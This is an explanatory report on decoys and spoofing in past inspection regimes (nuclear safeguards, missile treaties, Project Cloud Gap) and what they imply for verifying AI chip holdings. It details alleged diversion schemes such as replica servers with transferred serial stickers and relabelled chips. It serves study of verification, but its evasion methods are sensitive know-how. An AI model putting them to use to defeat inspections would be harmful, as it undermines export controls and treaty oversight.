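# Decoys and spoofing in past inspection regimes and what they imply for compute verification

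## What does an inspector have to establish, and how can it be faked?

Verification means checking whether a party to an agreement, or a buyer bound by a rule, is doing what it promised. Nuclear inspectors, arms control teams and customs officers have done this for decades, and some of the people they inspect have always tried to deceive them. They have used decoys, objects or sites made to pass for something else, and spoofing, feeding a false signal to a sensor or tracking system. Governments and researchers now want to verify the hardware behind AI, and in one recent case of chip diversion, the people involved staged replica servers as decoys for inspectors.

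Most verification starts from a declaration, the inspected party's statement of what it holds, where, and for what purpose. Inspectors then visit, count and measure, and compare what they find with evidence the party does not control, such as satellite images or a supplier's books. Even a false declaration is useful because, as Baker (2023) points out in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, it forces a cheat to tell a more detailed lie. If Russia reported only its total number of long-range missiles, an outsider would need to know about many bases to disprove the figure, but one visit can be enough when it reports a number for each base.

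Detailed lies also tend to contradict each other. Syria's atomic energy agency bought large quantities of barite, a dense mineral, between 2002 and 2006. Syria said the barite was for radiation therapy rooms in hospitals, but the end use listed on the shipping papers was acid filtration. Nuclear inspectors counted this mismatch among their reasons for thinking Syria had very likely tried to build a secret reactor.

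### Chips, servers, clusters and data centres

An accelerator, or AI chip, is a processor built for training or running AI models. Manufacturers mount several in a server, and operators wire servers together into a cluster that can work on a single task. A data centre is a building that supplies one or more clusters with power and cooling. Compute verification means checking claims about where the chips are, how many there are, who uses them and for what workload, meaning the computation a group of chips is running.

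*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) gives practical reasons for monitoring chips rather than electricity, data or algorithms. Electricity has too many other uses, and stored data and algorithms take up too little space. Large-scale AI needs thousands of specialised chips, which are hard to mistake for anything else and awkward to hide in quantity.

Large computing facilities are harder to hide than small ones. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) measures facilities in equivalents of the H100, an Nvidia chip. Ten thousand of them draw about 10 megawatts and need conspicuous cooling equipment, while one hundred fit in a 12-metre container. The paper also cites figures from the research group Epoch AI, which counted 20.2 million frontier AI chips worldwide and traced 15.7 million to an owning company, but matched only 15% of the total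 to specific buildings. Epoch AI looked only for large facilities, and a government with spies and subpoenas should do better. Still, the gap suggests that sales records are much more useful for finding out who owns a chip than where it is.

There is also no agreement on how many chips are worth looking for. Nuclear inspectors work with a "significant quantity", the approximate amount of material for which the possibility of making a bomb cannot be ruled out. For plutonium, this is 8 kilograms. Baker, Kulp and their co-authors concentrate on thousands of high-end chips running for several months. A draft treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), would start monitoring at the equivalent of 16 H100s. That threshold is more than a hundred times lower and would make an inspector's job much harder.

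### Correctness and completeness

A declaration is correct if everything in it is true, and complete if it leaves out nothing that the rules required. Inspectors check the two in different ways. They can check correctness by going through the declared items, but they have no list of what was left out, so ten clean visits to ten declared sites don't rule out an undeclared eleventh.

Nuclear inspectors learned this from Iraq. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) checks that states without nuclear weapons keep their nuclear material in peaceful use, and for years it concentrated on declared facilities. Iraq, as Baker recounts, came close to making a weapon at secret ones. In response, according to its glossary of safeguards terms (IAEA, 2022), the agency began a reform programme in 1993 to verify that states' declarations were complete as well as correct. This led in 1997 to a model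 agreement giving inspectors wider access and more information. Even so, outsiders have sometimes exposed secret programmes before inspectors did. Wasil, Barnett and colleagues (2024), in *Governing dual-use technologies*, note that an Iranian opposition group exposed Iran's secret nuclear programme in 2002, and that defectors exposed the Soviet Union's biological weapons.

Baker and colleagues carry the distinction over to AI and split each half again. For declared computing, a verifier has to ask whether the operator really ran what it claims to have run, and whether that work obeys the rules. For undeclared computing, the verifier has to ask whether known data centres are doing extra work on the side, and whether there are clusters that nobody has declared at all. A rational cheat will go wherever detection is least likely. So if a verifier has a 95% chance of catching three of these violations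 and a 20% chance of catching the remaining one, the chance that matters is roughly 20%. (Small violations spread across several categories complicate the sum.)

An inspector has to find both undeclared work inside known clusters and clusters that are hidden altogether, but technical proposals tend to address only one of these. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) describes a way to record a cryptographic fingerprint of all traffic entering and leaving a data centre, so that the operator can later show that its declared workloads account for that traffic. The method is meant to detect undeclared work inside a known cluster and does not cover hidden clusters. Koopmanschap and Barten expect the search for hidden capacity to fail before other parts of a verification system do, as ever smaller facilities become worth finding. They think the search would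 be smaller if inspectors tracked every new chip from the factory onwards, because inspectors would then only have to look for chips that already existed when the agreement began.

### Six claims that a deception can falsify

Deceptions are easier to compare when sorted by the claim they make false. The IAEA lists several deceptions that nuclear inspectors prepare for, including dummy fuel assemblies and material borrowed from another plant for an inspection.

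| Claim | How a deceiver falsifies it | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Identity: "this is the item we declared" | A replica or a false label | Dummy fuel assemblies take the place of real ones |
| Quantity: "we have this many" | Moving items between sites so that inspectors count them twice | One plant borrows nuclear material from another on inspection day |
| Location: "it is here" | A false position report | A tanker broadcasts coordinates far from the port where it is loading |
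| Ownership: "this firm is the buyer" | A front company | A trading firm orders AI chips as end user and passes them to a barred customer |
| Purpose: "we use it for this" | A permitted use as cover | Syria described its barite as hospital shielding |
| Absence: "there is nothing else" | A hidden site | Iraq pursued a weapon at undeclared facilities |

A false claim of absence makes a declaration incomplete. The other deceptions mostly make it incorrect, though they often cover for equipment that has been moved to an undeclared site. The IAEA's list also includes tampering with seals and cameras and obstructing inspectors. The table has no row for these because they interfere with the means of checking and can support any kind of lie.

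A check that works against one kind of deception may be useless against another. Counting doesn't expose replicas, because they are counted as real. If a plant borrows fuel from another plant, even close examination will find only genuine fuel, so the IAEA inspects two or more plants at the same time. But a serious violation usually takes several lies at once. Someone who diverts servers to a forbidden customer may need a front company to buy them, replicas to show to visitors, and a false account of where the real servers went. An inspector who exposes any one of these has reason to doubt the rest.

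### Missed violations and false alarms

An inspector can miss a violation or raise an alarm over an honest party, and reducing one error usually increases the other. At plants that handle nuclear material as powder or liquid, the books never balance exactly because every measurement carries some error, so inspectors have to decide how large a gap is suspicious. If the errors follow a bell curve and the inspector raises the alarm at three standard deviations, an honest plant will trigger it about 0.3% of the time, but a theft exactly three standard deviations in size will go undetected half the time. Lowering the threshold to two raises the chance of catching that theft to about 84%, but it also raises the false alarm rate to nearly 5%. The IAEA generally keeps the false alarm rate at around 1% to limit the number of discrepancies it must investigate.

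Chips are discrete objects, so counting them avoids this difficulty. It returns when inspectors rely on indirect signs such as heat or power use. Koopmanschap and Barten cite an estimate that 10,000 to 30,000 data centres worldwide draw more than 0.1 megawatts, enough to run about 100 H100s. A search method with a false alarm rate of just 1% would wrongly flag 100 to 300 of them, perhaps while looking for a single violation.

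Detection does not have to be certain to deter cheating. The IAEA says it cannot give absolute assurance and relies on the risk of early discovery to deter states. Baker reports that the IAEA's standard is a 90% chance of detecting the diversion of the most sensitive material from declared facilities, and its inspectors also use sampling levels of 50% and 20%. If a cheat gains G by escaping notice and loses L by getting caught, cheating has a negative expected payoff once the probability of detection exceeds G / (G + L). When the loss is nine times the gain, any probability above 10% is enough.

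By the same formula, a government that believed a secret AI project would bring it lasting dominance might value the gain at nine times the loss, and only a 90% chance of discovery would then deter it. Discovery must also come in time. The IAEA plans its inspections around estimates of how long it takes to make bomb components, such as seven to ten days from plutonium metal and three to twelve months from low-enriched uranium. Frontier AI development tends to take months, so a yearly visit could easily come after the forbidden model was finished.

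### Private buyers and sovereign states

Two groups want to verify AI chips. The first is governments enforcing export controls. The United States has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022, and its officials want to know whether private buyers abroad keep the chips they order. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, observes that such controls depend on being able to check who uses the goods after sale, spot diversion through third countries and stop barred users from renting equivalent computing power. The controls provide none of these abilities.

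The second group would be the parties to a treaty, or an agency acting for them, checking what states do on their own territory. Ansari finds that such international proposals are at the conceptual or early negotiation stage, and that the technical tools a treaty would need most are the least mature. The two projects can overlap. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) proposes both an international inspection agency and an allied export control regime that excludes China. The controls would serve partly as an incentive to join the agency.

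A state has more means of deceiving inspectors than a smuggler does. A smuggler has to deceive customs officers, banks and suppliers, and can rent a warehouse but can't clear the people out of a province. A state controls its borders, police and power grid. It can order companies to cooperate, punish people who talk, and build a decoy or a hidden facility on a scale no smuggler could afford. Ansari thinks even states would struggle to tamper with thousands of chips one at a time, and worries more that they could corrupt a whole production run at the design, packaging or manufacturing stage.

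A treaty can help the verifier, however, because parties can agree to declare their holdings, admit inspectors and not interfere with each other's satellites. An exporting government has no police powers in the buyer's country and depends on local cooperation, though it can get good records of what its own companies shipped. A verifier may not have such records if the state it is inspecting makes its own chips.

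This limits every comparison between past inspections and AI. A check that exposes a front company may fail against a ministry that can issue genuine papers for a false purpose. A Cold War deception that took an army to stage is weak evidence of what a chip broker will attempt. A method that worked because a treaty guaranteed access may be unavailable to an export officer who has to request access.

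### Is nuclear arms control a useful model?

McNamara (2024), in *Nuclear arms control policies and safety in artificial intelligence*, reports that some specialists find the nuclear precedent a valuable guide, while others consider it a distraction from building rules for something new. The best argument for the precedent is its record. Fujimoto and Benz (2026), in *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks*, choose the nuclear model partly because no other field offers as much experience of hostile superpowers agreeing on checks that both could trust. Baker found no known major failure in the strongest nuclear verification systems, though an undiscovered failure would not appear in that record. Baker argues that with enough preparation, above all secure ways to inspect chips without exposing secrets, the foreseeable problems of AI verification would be no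 worse than problems that states have already managed. According to Fujimoto and Benz, the main objections to the nuclear model are that private companies lead AI development, the product is digital, and it changes faster than diplomats negotiate. They add that treaty inspectors could tell two outwardly identical Soviet missiles apart by their neutron emissions, while no comparable measurement can show in advance that an AI system will cause harm.

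These objections apply more strongly to controlling AI models than to tracking chips. Chips are physical objects, and Koopmanschap and Barten note that a single company, TSMC, makes almost all of the advanced logic inside them. But inspectors can detect uranium and plutonium by their radiation, whereas a chip in a crate emits nothing and a running chip emits heat, like any other computer.

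## How have AI chips been diverted so far, and which checks failed?

US prosecutors have described one diversion of AI chips in far more detail than any other. It involves Super Micro Computer, a Californian company that builds servers around Nvidia's chips, and a buyer that ordered about $2.5 billion of these servers. In March 2026 the US government charged three people with conspiring to send the servers to China without the required export licences: Yih-Shyan Liaw, a co-founder and board member of Super Micro; Ruei-Tsang Chang, a manager in its Taiwan office; and Ting-Wei Sun, an outside contractor whom prosecutors call a "fixer". Super Micro is not a defendant, and its chief executive says the accused deceived the company too.

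### What has been admitted in the Super Micro case

Sun pleaded guilty on 8 October 2026 as part of a deal with prosecutors. The four counts include conspiracies to violate export controls and to obstruct justice (AsiaOne, *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in scheme to divert AI servers*, 2026). Sentencing is scheduled for September 2027 (Constantin, *Super Micro case 'fixer' pleads guilty to sending AI servers to China*, 2026).

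Liaw has pleaded not guilty. As Gerut (2026) reports in *Supermicro investigation clears CEO in alleged $2.5 billion smuggling scheme*, Liaw's trial moved from November 2026 to March 2027 after the defence lawyer disclosed that a grand jury had subpoenaed documents from the company. Chang was a fugitive when prosecutors announced the charges, and according to Constantin had still not appeared in court by October. (Bloomberg reported in May that Chang had pleaded not guilty, which is hard to square with this.)

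Sun's plea leaves little doubt that a conspiracy existed, but it doesn't establish what Liaw or Chang did. Nearly all the details that follow come from the indictment, and none has yet been tested at trial.

### How the servers reached China

The U.S. Attorney's Office for the Southern District of New York alleges in *Three Charged With Conspiring To Unlawfully Divert U.S. Artificial Intelligence Technology* that Liaw and Chang worked with brokers who had customers in China. The two allegedly directed executives of a Southeast Asian firm, called Company-1 in the indictment, to order servers as though for the firm's own use. Super Micro often assembled the servers in the United States, shipped them to its facilities in Taiwan and then delivered them to Company-1. A logistics company repacked them in unmarked boxes and sent them on to China. To get the orders approved inside Super Micro, the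 defendants and Company-1 supplied false records naming Company-1 as the end user.

Company-1 bought about $2.5 billion of servers between 2024 and 2025. Prosecutors gave a precise figure for the diversion in only one period, late April to mid-May 2025, when at least $510 million of servers went to China. If an eight-chip server costs $300,000 to $500,000 (an assumed range), that is roughly 1,000 to 1,700 servers, or 8,000 to 14,000 chips, in about three weeks.

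The indictment doesn't name the buyer. Bloomberg's *US learnt to suspect Nvidia chips were smuggled to Alibaba via Thailand* (2026) cites people familiar with the matter who say that the buyer was OBON, a Bangkok company involved in Thailand's national AI effort, and that some of the servers went to the Chinese technology group Alibaba. US authorities have not publicly accused either company. Alibaba denies any involvement and says it has never used banned Nvidia chips in its data centres. Bloomberg could not reach OBON, whose listed phone number no longer worked.

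If the sources are right, the front company was OBON, which had announced in May 2024 that it would put Nvidia servers into a small data centre in Bangkok. A reviewer who looked it up would have found a plausible AI business, and would have had to ask whether it was large enough for its orders.

### How the scheme survived company checks

Super Micro's export compliance team did make inquiries about Company-1, which brought in nearly $100 million of revenue in the quarter ending June 2024 and was at one point Super Micro's eleventh most profitable customer. According to the indictment, this rapid growth led Super Micro to audit Company-1 and pause shipments in October 2024. Bloomberg found a matching fall in OBON's AI server imports in commercial trade records.

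Sales then resumed. According to *How prosecutors allege Supermicro-linked employees and associates diverted AI servers to China*, a summary of the indictment, Liaw and Chang allegedly worked to get the holds lifted. Chang also allegedly arranged with Company-1's executives to manage the auditors' access, found a "friendly" auditor, and helped to produce false leases. The leases were meant to show that Company-1 had enough data centre space for everything it was buying. A customer can only run as many servers as it can power and cool, so the size of the orders would have been difficult to explain without the leases.

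The compliance team had chosen a good warning sign but had no trustworthy way to follow it up. The people allegedly running the scheme included a board member and a manager in the office that handled the shipments. They could find out what the auditors wanted to see and had some influence over who did the audits.

A separate review in 2024 also failed to detect the alleged smuggling. Super Micro's outside auditor, EY, had resigned in the middle of its work, and a board member led an inquiry that included examining 11 export transactions. Gerut reports that the inquiry found no sign that anyone at the company had tried to get around export controls, although the alleged smuggling was under way at the time.

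A reviewer who picks 11 of a company's export transactions at random can easily miss the corrupt ones. If 5% are corrupt, the chance of picking none of them is 0.95 to the eleventh power, or about 57%. If 10% are corrupt, the chance is still about 31%. A larger sample would be more likely to include a corrupt transaction, but that might not have helped much, because the file would have contained papers naming Company-1 as the end user.

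In April 2025 the compliance team paused shipments to Company-1 again, but soon lifted the hold. OBON's imports rose steeply that month and in May. The United States was about to require permits for AI chip sales to Thailand, which would have given a smuggler good reason to hurry. The Trump administration dropped the rule before it took effect. The $510 million of servers was diverted during the same weeks.

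### Replica servers in the warehouse

By August 2025 the compliance team had ordered another review, and auditors would now visit the warehouses where Company-1 was supposed to be storing its servers. Those servers were already in China. Prosecutors say the defendants put thousands of "dummy" servers in their place, non-working physical replicas of Super Micro's products. Company-1 also paid for off-site entertainment for one of the auditors during the visit.

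Storage made the deception much easier, because a boxed server only has to be present and look right. But storing thousands of AI servers should also have looked odd, because they are expensive and lose value as newer chips arrive, so leaving them in boxes wastes a great deal of money. Before opening any boxes, an auditor could have asked why the company wasn't using the servers.

Several days after the August visit, the US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security, which enforces export controls, asked for a hold on all shipments to Company-1. Unlike the company's own pauses, this hold was still in force when the indictment was filed in March 2026.

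The bureau also arranged an end-use check, a visit by the exporting government to confirm who has the goods and how they are used. Before the December 2025 check, Sun and a broker allegedly went to a warehouse that Company-1 had rented and unpacked some of the replicas from the August audit. They used a hair dryer to remove labels and serial number stickers, put these on the replicas and their boxes, and repacked the replicas in Super Micro boxes. According to the indictment, Sun also made false statements to the Commerce officer during the inspection.

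The stickers show that they expected a serial number check. An officer can compare the labels in the warehouse with the manufacturer's list of serial numbers, which exposes a simple replica with no number or the wrong one. But a match proves only that the right sticker is in the room. By the time of the visit, the servers from the spring shipments had been gone for about seven months.

Surveillance cameras recorded the relabelling, and prosecutors published stills from the footage. They have not said whose cameras these were or when investigators obtained the recordings. It is also unclear whether the staging fooled the Commerce officer. The US Attorney's Office describes it as "an attempt to pass an inspection" but does not give the result. The officer may have missed the deception, which the footage later revealed, or investigators may already have known about it before the visit.

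### What exposed the scheme?

No public account explains what first led investigators to Company-1. The Commerce Department's request for a hold came so soon after the August audit that the two may be connected. Auditors might have reported something suspicious, but officials might also have been following the buyer for months and acted once they had enough evidence.

Investigators may also have had an earlier lead. The Wall Street Journal, in *Indictment of Super Micro Co-Founder Has a Long Backstory* (2026), reports that Super Micro received Justice Department subpoenas after Hindenburg Research, a firm that bets against companies' shares, published a critical report in August 2024. Among other things, the report criticised the company for rehiring Liaw, who had left during an earlier accounting investigation. Federal investigators were therefore requesting documents from Super Micro well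 before the largest known shipments, although this doesn't show that the subpoenas uncovered the diversion.

In August 2026, Super Micro announced the results of a further internal investigation. Independent directors, with outside lawyers and forensic accountants, reviewed the transactions in the indictment and a selection of other customers. They found no evidence that current senior managers had known of the scheme or that the company had sold controlled products to banned companies or individuals. The second finding is only weakly reassuring, because on paper Super Micro had sold the servers to Company-1, and a front company lets a seller truthfully say that it sold nothing to a banned buyer. Super Micro dismissed some employees in sales, technical support and business development for breaking company policy.

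### The Megaspeed investigation

Megaspeed is a cloud computing company in Singapore that acquired Nvidia chips. There is much less evidence against it, with no guilty plea, published footage or indictment setting out a scheme. The public record is mostly a timeline from the U.S. Department of Justice's *Joint Statement from Department of Commerce and Department of Justice* (2026).

According to the statement, the Commerce Department noticed suspicious activity while monitoring for possible chip diversion and opened an investigation in 2024. In May 2025 its investigators asked Nvidia for records of direct and indirect sales to Megaspeed. In June, Nvidia put Megaspeed on its "no sell" list. The same month, US agents accompanied by Singaporean law enforcement carried out an end-use check at the company and interviewed its chief executive. The Justice Department then took over the lead in a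 criminal investigation.

Singapore's authorities began their own investigation of Megaspeed in February 2025 over possible false declarations connected to server purchases, according to *Trump Admin Threatens Action Against Megaspeed Amid Nvidia Scandal* (Greenwood and Cameron, 2026). This may have helped the American agents, who had local police with them and did not have to rely on the company's goodwill alone.

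The joint statement omits what the agents found in June 2025, including how many chips they saw, how many Megaspeed should have had, and whether any were missing. It refers only to "any criminal conduct that may have occurred" and announces no charges. *DOJ Probes Ex-Megaspeed Executive Alice Huang Over Alleged Foreign-Agent Violations, CBS Reports* (Faisal, 2026) reported in December 2026 that the former chief executive had not been charged. The case therefore can't yet be counted as a confirmed diversion or a successful inspection.

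The Megaspeed case shows how slowly a government's suspicions can reach a supplier. Nvidia decided to stop selling to Megaspeed at least five months after the US Commerce Department opened its investigation. The department has two formal ways to cut off a customer. It can put the firm on the Entity List, a public list of organisations that need a licence to receive US goods, or send the supplier an "is informed" letter saying that sales to that customer need a licence. Nvidia told the *Financial Times* that neither had happened with Megaspeed and that its block was voluntary. A warning to the supplier may also alert the suspect, so there can be good reasons to stay silent, but chips can keep moving while investigators build their case.

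On 1 December 2026, Jensen Huang, who ran Nvidia when it blocked Megaspeed, gave two House committees an 11-hour closed-door interview. Huang said in a prepared statement that, to the best of his knowledge, Megaspeed did not divert chips to China (Gioino 2026, *'Troubling and potentially telling'*). Gregory Meeks, the senior Democrat on the Foreign Affairs Committee, said afterwards that Huang had admitted under oath that some Nvidia chips had been diverted there. Meeks's account concerns Nvidia chips in general, so it doesn't contradict Huang's statement about Megaspeed.

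The committee's Republican majority reported that Huang did not know or could not recall how many chips Nvidia had sold to Megaspeed, what checks it had made on the company, or why it had stopped selling to it. A chief executive might well not remember one customer's figures, but an inspector needs to know how many chips were sold to tell whether any are missing.

Two days later Huang testified in public before the Senate Banking Committee. Its chairman, Tim Scott, raised reports that Chinese developers were remotely using advanced American chips in places such as Singapore, Malaysia and Thailand (Hendrix 2026, *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*). This would be a different problem from smuggling, because a cloud company can serve a customer in China without moving any chips, and an inspector who counted its servers would find all of them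 in place.

### False buyers and an invented brand

Other cases relied on simpler lies. In February 2025 Singapore charged three men with fraud, accusing them of misleading server suppliers about who would end up with the equipment. The servers went from Singapore to Malaysia. Singapore's law minister, K. Shanmugam, said the following week that the servers might contain Nvidia chips and that the authorities did not yet know whether Malaysia was their final destination. Because the servers had left Singapore, investigators also had to obtain records from Malaysia and needed its government's help.

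In December 2025 the US Justice Department announced a case in which smugglers disguised the chips themselves. Prosecutors said that intermediaries bought Nvidia processors by claiming the chips were for customers in the United States or in countries that needed no licence. Workers at American warehouses then replaced the Nvidia labels with ones reading "Sandkyan", which prosecutors believe is an invented brand. Shipping papers described the goods as ordinary computer parts. A Texas company and its owner had already pleaded guilty in a scheme that involved at least $160 million of exports and attempted exports.

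Reading the labels would not have exposed either scheme. The fake Sandkyan labels were meant to stop customs officers from noticing that real chips were leaving. In Super Micro's case, an inspector was meant to see real labels on fake servers and believe the goods had stayed. A customs officer could have discovered the false labelling by opening a Sandkyan box and recognising the processor inside, but officers have to choose which of a great many boxes to open.

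Some smuggling has come to light because suppliers were suspicious. Nvidia says its checks on customers have led to prosecutions, and cites a scheme through Thailand that US authorities thwarted and made public in March 2026. Buyers can also provide evidence, because they may have to report to their own government purchases that they must conceal from Washington. Bloomberg reports that the Chinese parent of one official Nvidia partner disclosed to Beijing that it had bought Super Micro servers containing banned chips.

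### How many chips have been smuggled?

The Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, estimated in 2025 that smugglers had brought between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips into China during 2024, with a median estimate of 140,000. The wide range reflects the limited evidence available at the time, which consisted of scattered press reports, sellers' advertisements and a few known cases.

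At the prices assumed above, the $2.5 billion in the Super Micro case would buy roughly 5,000 to 8,300 servers, or 40,000 to 67,000 chips. A single buyer could therefore account for a large share of the median estimate for 2024. But Company-1's purchases were spread over two years, and the only diversion with a precise date and value took place in 2025. The case makes very large totals more plausible, but it doesn't show where in the range the true figure for 2024 lies.

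Prosecutions since then give only a lower limit on smuggling, because they leave out anyone who has not been caught. By November 2026 the U.S. Department of Justice had charged 17 defendants in six investigations under the Trump administration, over what it called billions of dollars' worth of semiconductors. Constantin reports that in early October prosecutors charged a California man with sending $300 million of AI servers to China. More cases could mean more smuggling or better enforcement, and we can't tell which from the charges alone.

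### What each check found

| Check | What the checkers had in front of them | Did it catch anything? |
|---|---|---|
| End-user paperwork, Super Micro | False records and leases in Company-1's name | No. The orders went through |
| Sales monitoring, Super Micro | Rapid growth in one customer's orders | Yes, it raised suspicion. Shipments resumed after pauses in October 2024 and April 2025 |
| Board review, Super Micro, 2024 | Eleven export transactions | No |
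| Company audit, Super Micro, August 2025 | Thousands of replica servers in warehouses | Unclear. The Commerce Department asked for a hold days later, but no one has explained why |
| Government visit, Super Micro, December 2025 | Replicas with transferred labels, and false statements from Sun | Unclear. Prosecutors have not published the officer's findings |
| Warehouse cameras, Super Micro, December 2025 | Sun and a broker moving labels onto replicas | Yes. The footage became evidence |
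| Government visit, Megaspeed, June 2025 | Not public | Unclear. A criminal investigation followed, with no charges announced |
| Supplier refusal, Megaspeed, June 2025 | A government request for sales records a month earlier | It stopped further sales by Nvidia, but could not account for chips already delivered |
| Product labels and shipping papers, invented-brand case | Real Nvidia chips under the name Sandkyan | No, for the shipments that got through |

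## How can inspectors tell real equipment from replicas?

A replica only has to match whatever an inspector checks. In the Super Micro case, that meant the right shape and genuine stickers. Nuclear inspectors usually measure something that a fake lacks, such as the radiation from fuel that has spent years in a reactor.

How hard a replica is to detect depends on how much of the real item is missing. The IAEA uses "defect" to mean a significant difference between the declared amount of material and the amount its inspectors measure. In a gross defect, all or most of the material is missing. In a partial defect, some of it remains, and in a bias defect, only a small fraction is missing. By analogy, an empty server case would be a gross defect, a server with four of its eight chips removed would be a partial defect, and a large rack missing one chip would be a bias defect.

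### The glow of spent fuel

Reactor operators store used fuel in deep pools of water, in bundles of rods called assemblies. An operator who secretly removed an assembly to extract its plutonium could put a dummy in its place. The two might look alike from above, but only the real one makes the water around it glow. Its gamma rays knock electrons loose, and some of these travel faster than light does in water and so give off a faint, partly ultraviolet light called Cerenkov radiation.

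The IAEA's *Safeguards Techniques and Equipment* describes how inspectors identify spent fuel by its glow. They stand on a bridge over the pool and look straight down through a hand-held viewer that filters out most visible light. As the operator moves the bridge along a row, one inspector calls out each item as spent fuel, an empty space or something else, and a second compares the calls with the declaration.

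An inspector who only checks for light could mistake a dummy fuel assembly for a real one. Chen, Gerwing and colleagues (2003), in *Cerenkov Characteristics of BWR Assemblies Using a Prototype DCVD*, tested a digital viewer on dummies at two Swedish reactors. Some dummies were skeletons with no rods, and others had rods filled with lead, steel or helium. All were dark when alone but seemed to glow when real fuel surrounded them, because gamma rays from the neighbouring assemblies lit up the water inside. The pattern of the light could still reveal the dummies. Real assemblies were brighter in the centre than at the edges, while one skeleton was brightest on the side nearest its most radioactive neighbour.

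Partial defects are harder to find. The Finnish nuclear regulator, STUK (2001), describes the aim as detecting the removal of half or more of an assembly's rods, even if dummies have replaced them. According to *Improved Cherenkov Light Prediction Model for Enhanced DCVD Performance* (Branger, 2018), losing half the rods should dim the light by at least 30%. Inspectors can notice this only if they know how bright the assembly should be, which depends partly on its age. In Chen and colleagues' measurements, an assembly that had cooled for four years was about 35% dimmer than a similar one that had cooled for two. An operator could therefore try to hide missing rods by claiming that the fuel left the reactor earlier than it did. Neighbouring fuel can also hide a loss by making an assembly look brighter. One assembly with several neighbours measured 34% brighter than one of similar age with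 a single neighbour.

A careful cheat would also take rods from places where the viewer is less sensitive. *Combining DCVD Measurements At Different Alignments For Enhanced Partial Defect Detection Performance* found that sensitivity drops near the edges of an assembly, where the lifting handle can block the light, and proposed taking extra images there.

Researchers have used gamma emission tomography to look for single missing rods. The method builds a cross-section of the assembly from the gamma rays it emits. *Fuel rod classification from Passive Gamma Emission Tomography* (2020) tested it on assemblies that have gaps by design. One type contained 14 short rods that did not reach the upper part of the assembly, and the software correctly marked all 14 positions as empty there.

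The Cerenkov viewer is less precise but much faster. Orton, Parise and colleagues (2017), in *The International Atomic Energy Agency's Experience Verifying Spent Fuel*, report that it takes only a few seconds per assembly and doesn't require moving the fuel. The IAEA has used it to check whole pools holding thousands of assemblies before operators transferred the fuel to hard-to-reach storage.

### Neutrons from a sealed missile

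The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987 banned American and Soviet ground-launched missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres. The ban covered the Soviet SS-20 but not the SS-25, which had a range of 10,500 kilometres. The Soviet Union planned to turn some SS-20 bases into SS-25 bases and kept its SS-25s in sealed canisters on launch vehicles. American negotiators worried that some of those canisters might contain SS-20s.

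Inspectors told SS-20 and SS-25 missiles apart by their number of warheads. An SS-20 carried three and an SS-25 carried one, and warheads emit neutrons that inspectors can detect outside the canister. The Federation of American Scientists' *Inspections with Radiation Detection Equipment* describes the procedure. In the summer of 1989, an American team visited one base of each kind and recorded the neutrons from both missiles, with Soviet escorts confirming the data. Inspectors later compared each canister's reading with these benchmarks. If a reading differed from the benchmark by more than 50%, the Soviet side had to open the canister and show its contents. If the warheads were broadly similar, three would emit about three times as many neutrons as one, so the 50% margin left room for measurement error.

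The reading was also too crude to reveal much about how the warheads worked. Both sides recorded the data, and the inspected party could watch the whole process.

Inspectors could also pick one canister at random and have it opened, whatever the neutron readings were. This mattered partly because a cheat might have tried to shield an SS-20 or remove two of its warheads. If one canister in nine held a banned missile, a single opening would find it only 11% of the time. But the treaty allowed 20 short-notice inspections a year in its first three years, and a cheat could not know which canister a team would choose.

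Sandia Lab News reports that inspectors later used the same equipment under START and New START, two treaties on long-range weapons, to confirm that objects declared to be non-nuclear really were.

### Field Test 34

The INF inspectors only had to distinguish two known missiles. It is much harder to confirm that an object is a real nuclear warhead when its owner wants to keep the design secret. The United States had studied this problem two decades earlier in Project Cloud Gap. The United States had proposed that both superpowers dismantle warheads and transfer the uranium to peaceful uses, with 60,000 kilograms coming from the United States and 40,000 from the Soviet Union. Before letting Soviet inspectors watch the dismantling, American officials wanted to know whether it would be convincing and what it would reveal.

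The Arms Control and Disarmament Agency's *Demonstrated Destruction of Nuclear Weapons* (1969) describes a test of whether inspectors could tell real warheads from fakes. Between June and October 1967, 26 inspectors, nearly all of them serving military officers, followed 40 real warheads and 32 fakes through four government plants. The organisers made the fakes from training weapons and conventional munitions, and put some fissionable material inside. The inspectors worked in teams of two or four, with four levels of access, and had to call every weapon real unless they could give a reason to doubt it.

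| Access | What inspectors could use | Fakes correctly identified | All weapons correctly identified | Classified items exposed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest | Weight, dimensions and external features | 3% | 48% | 34 |
| Second | Also Geiger counters and a look through open access doors | 40% | 68% | 41 |
| Third | Also photographs, neutron counters and gamma spectrometers | 53% | 75% | 60 |
| Highest | Also X-ray plates | 62% | 80% | 112 |

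At the lowest level, the inspectors scored below the 56% they would have got by calling everything real. They missed almost every fake and rejected some genuine warheads, which the agency attributed partly to guesswork. Larger teams made little difference. Even with X-rays, no team correctly identified every weapon in a batch of 18.

The exact percentages depend on how good the fakes were, and better fakes would have lowered the scores. There were only four designs. The organisers expected three of them to fail, one each at the second, third and fourth levels, and the last, based on a training warhead for the Hawk anti-aircraft missile, to pass every check.

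The benefit of more access was uneven. Geiger counters and open doors raised the detection of fakes by 37 percentage points and exposed seven more classified items, while X-rays added only nine points and exposed another 52. The number of exposed items can understate the damage, though. The Atomic Energy Commission's *Project Cloud Gap* (1967), an internal memo from the body that ran the plants, warned that even a Geiger counter had revealed extremely sensitive details of some thermonuclear weapons.

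In a later paper exercise, five teams of laboratory specialists classified every weapon correctly using the information inspectors would get from watching it being taken apart. But reviewers scored the value of the secrets exposed by this final step at 445 points, compared with 97 for the X-rays.

The inspectors did even worse when they had to rely on the host's laboratories. They watched or performed tests on the uranium and plutonium recovered from the weapons, while plant staff secretly interfered with 187 of the 504 test operations. Staff once adjusted an instrument by remote control so that the uranium seemed to contain more of the weapons-usable isotope. In another test, the instrument heated a hidden sample instead of the one the inspector had installed. The inspectors caught seven of these deceptions, about 4%, mostly because equipment malfunctioned or a technician made a mistake.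 A team of three professional scientists caught none. The agency concluded that inspectors needed complete control of the laboratory.

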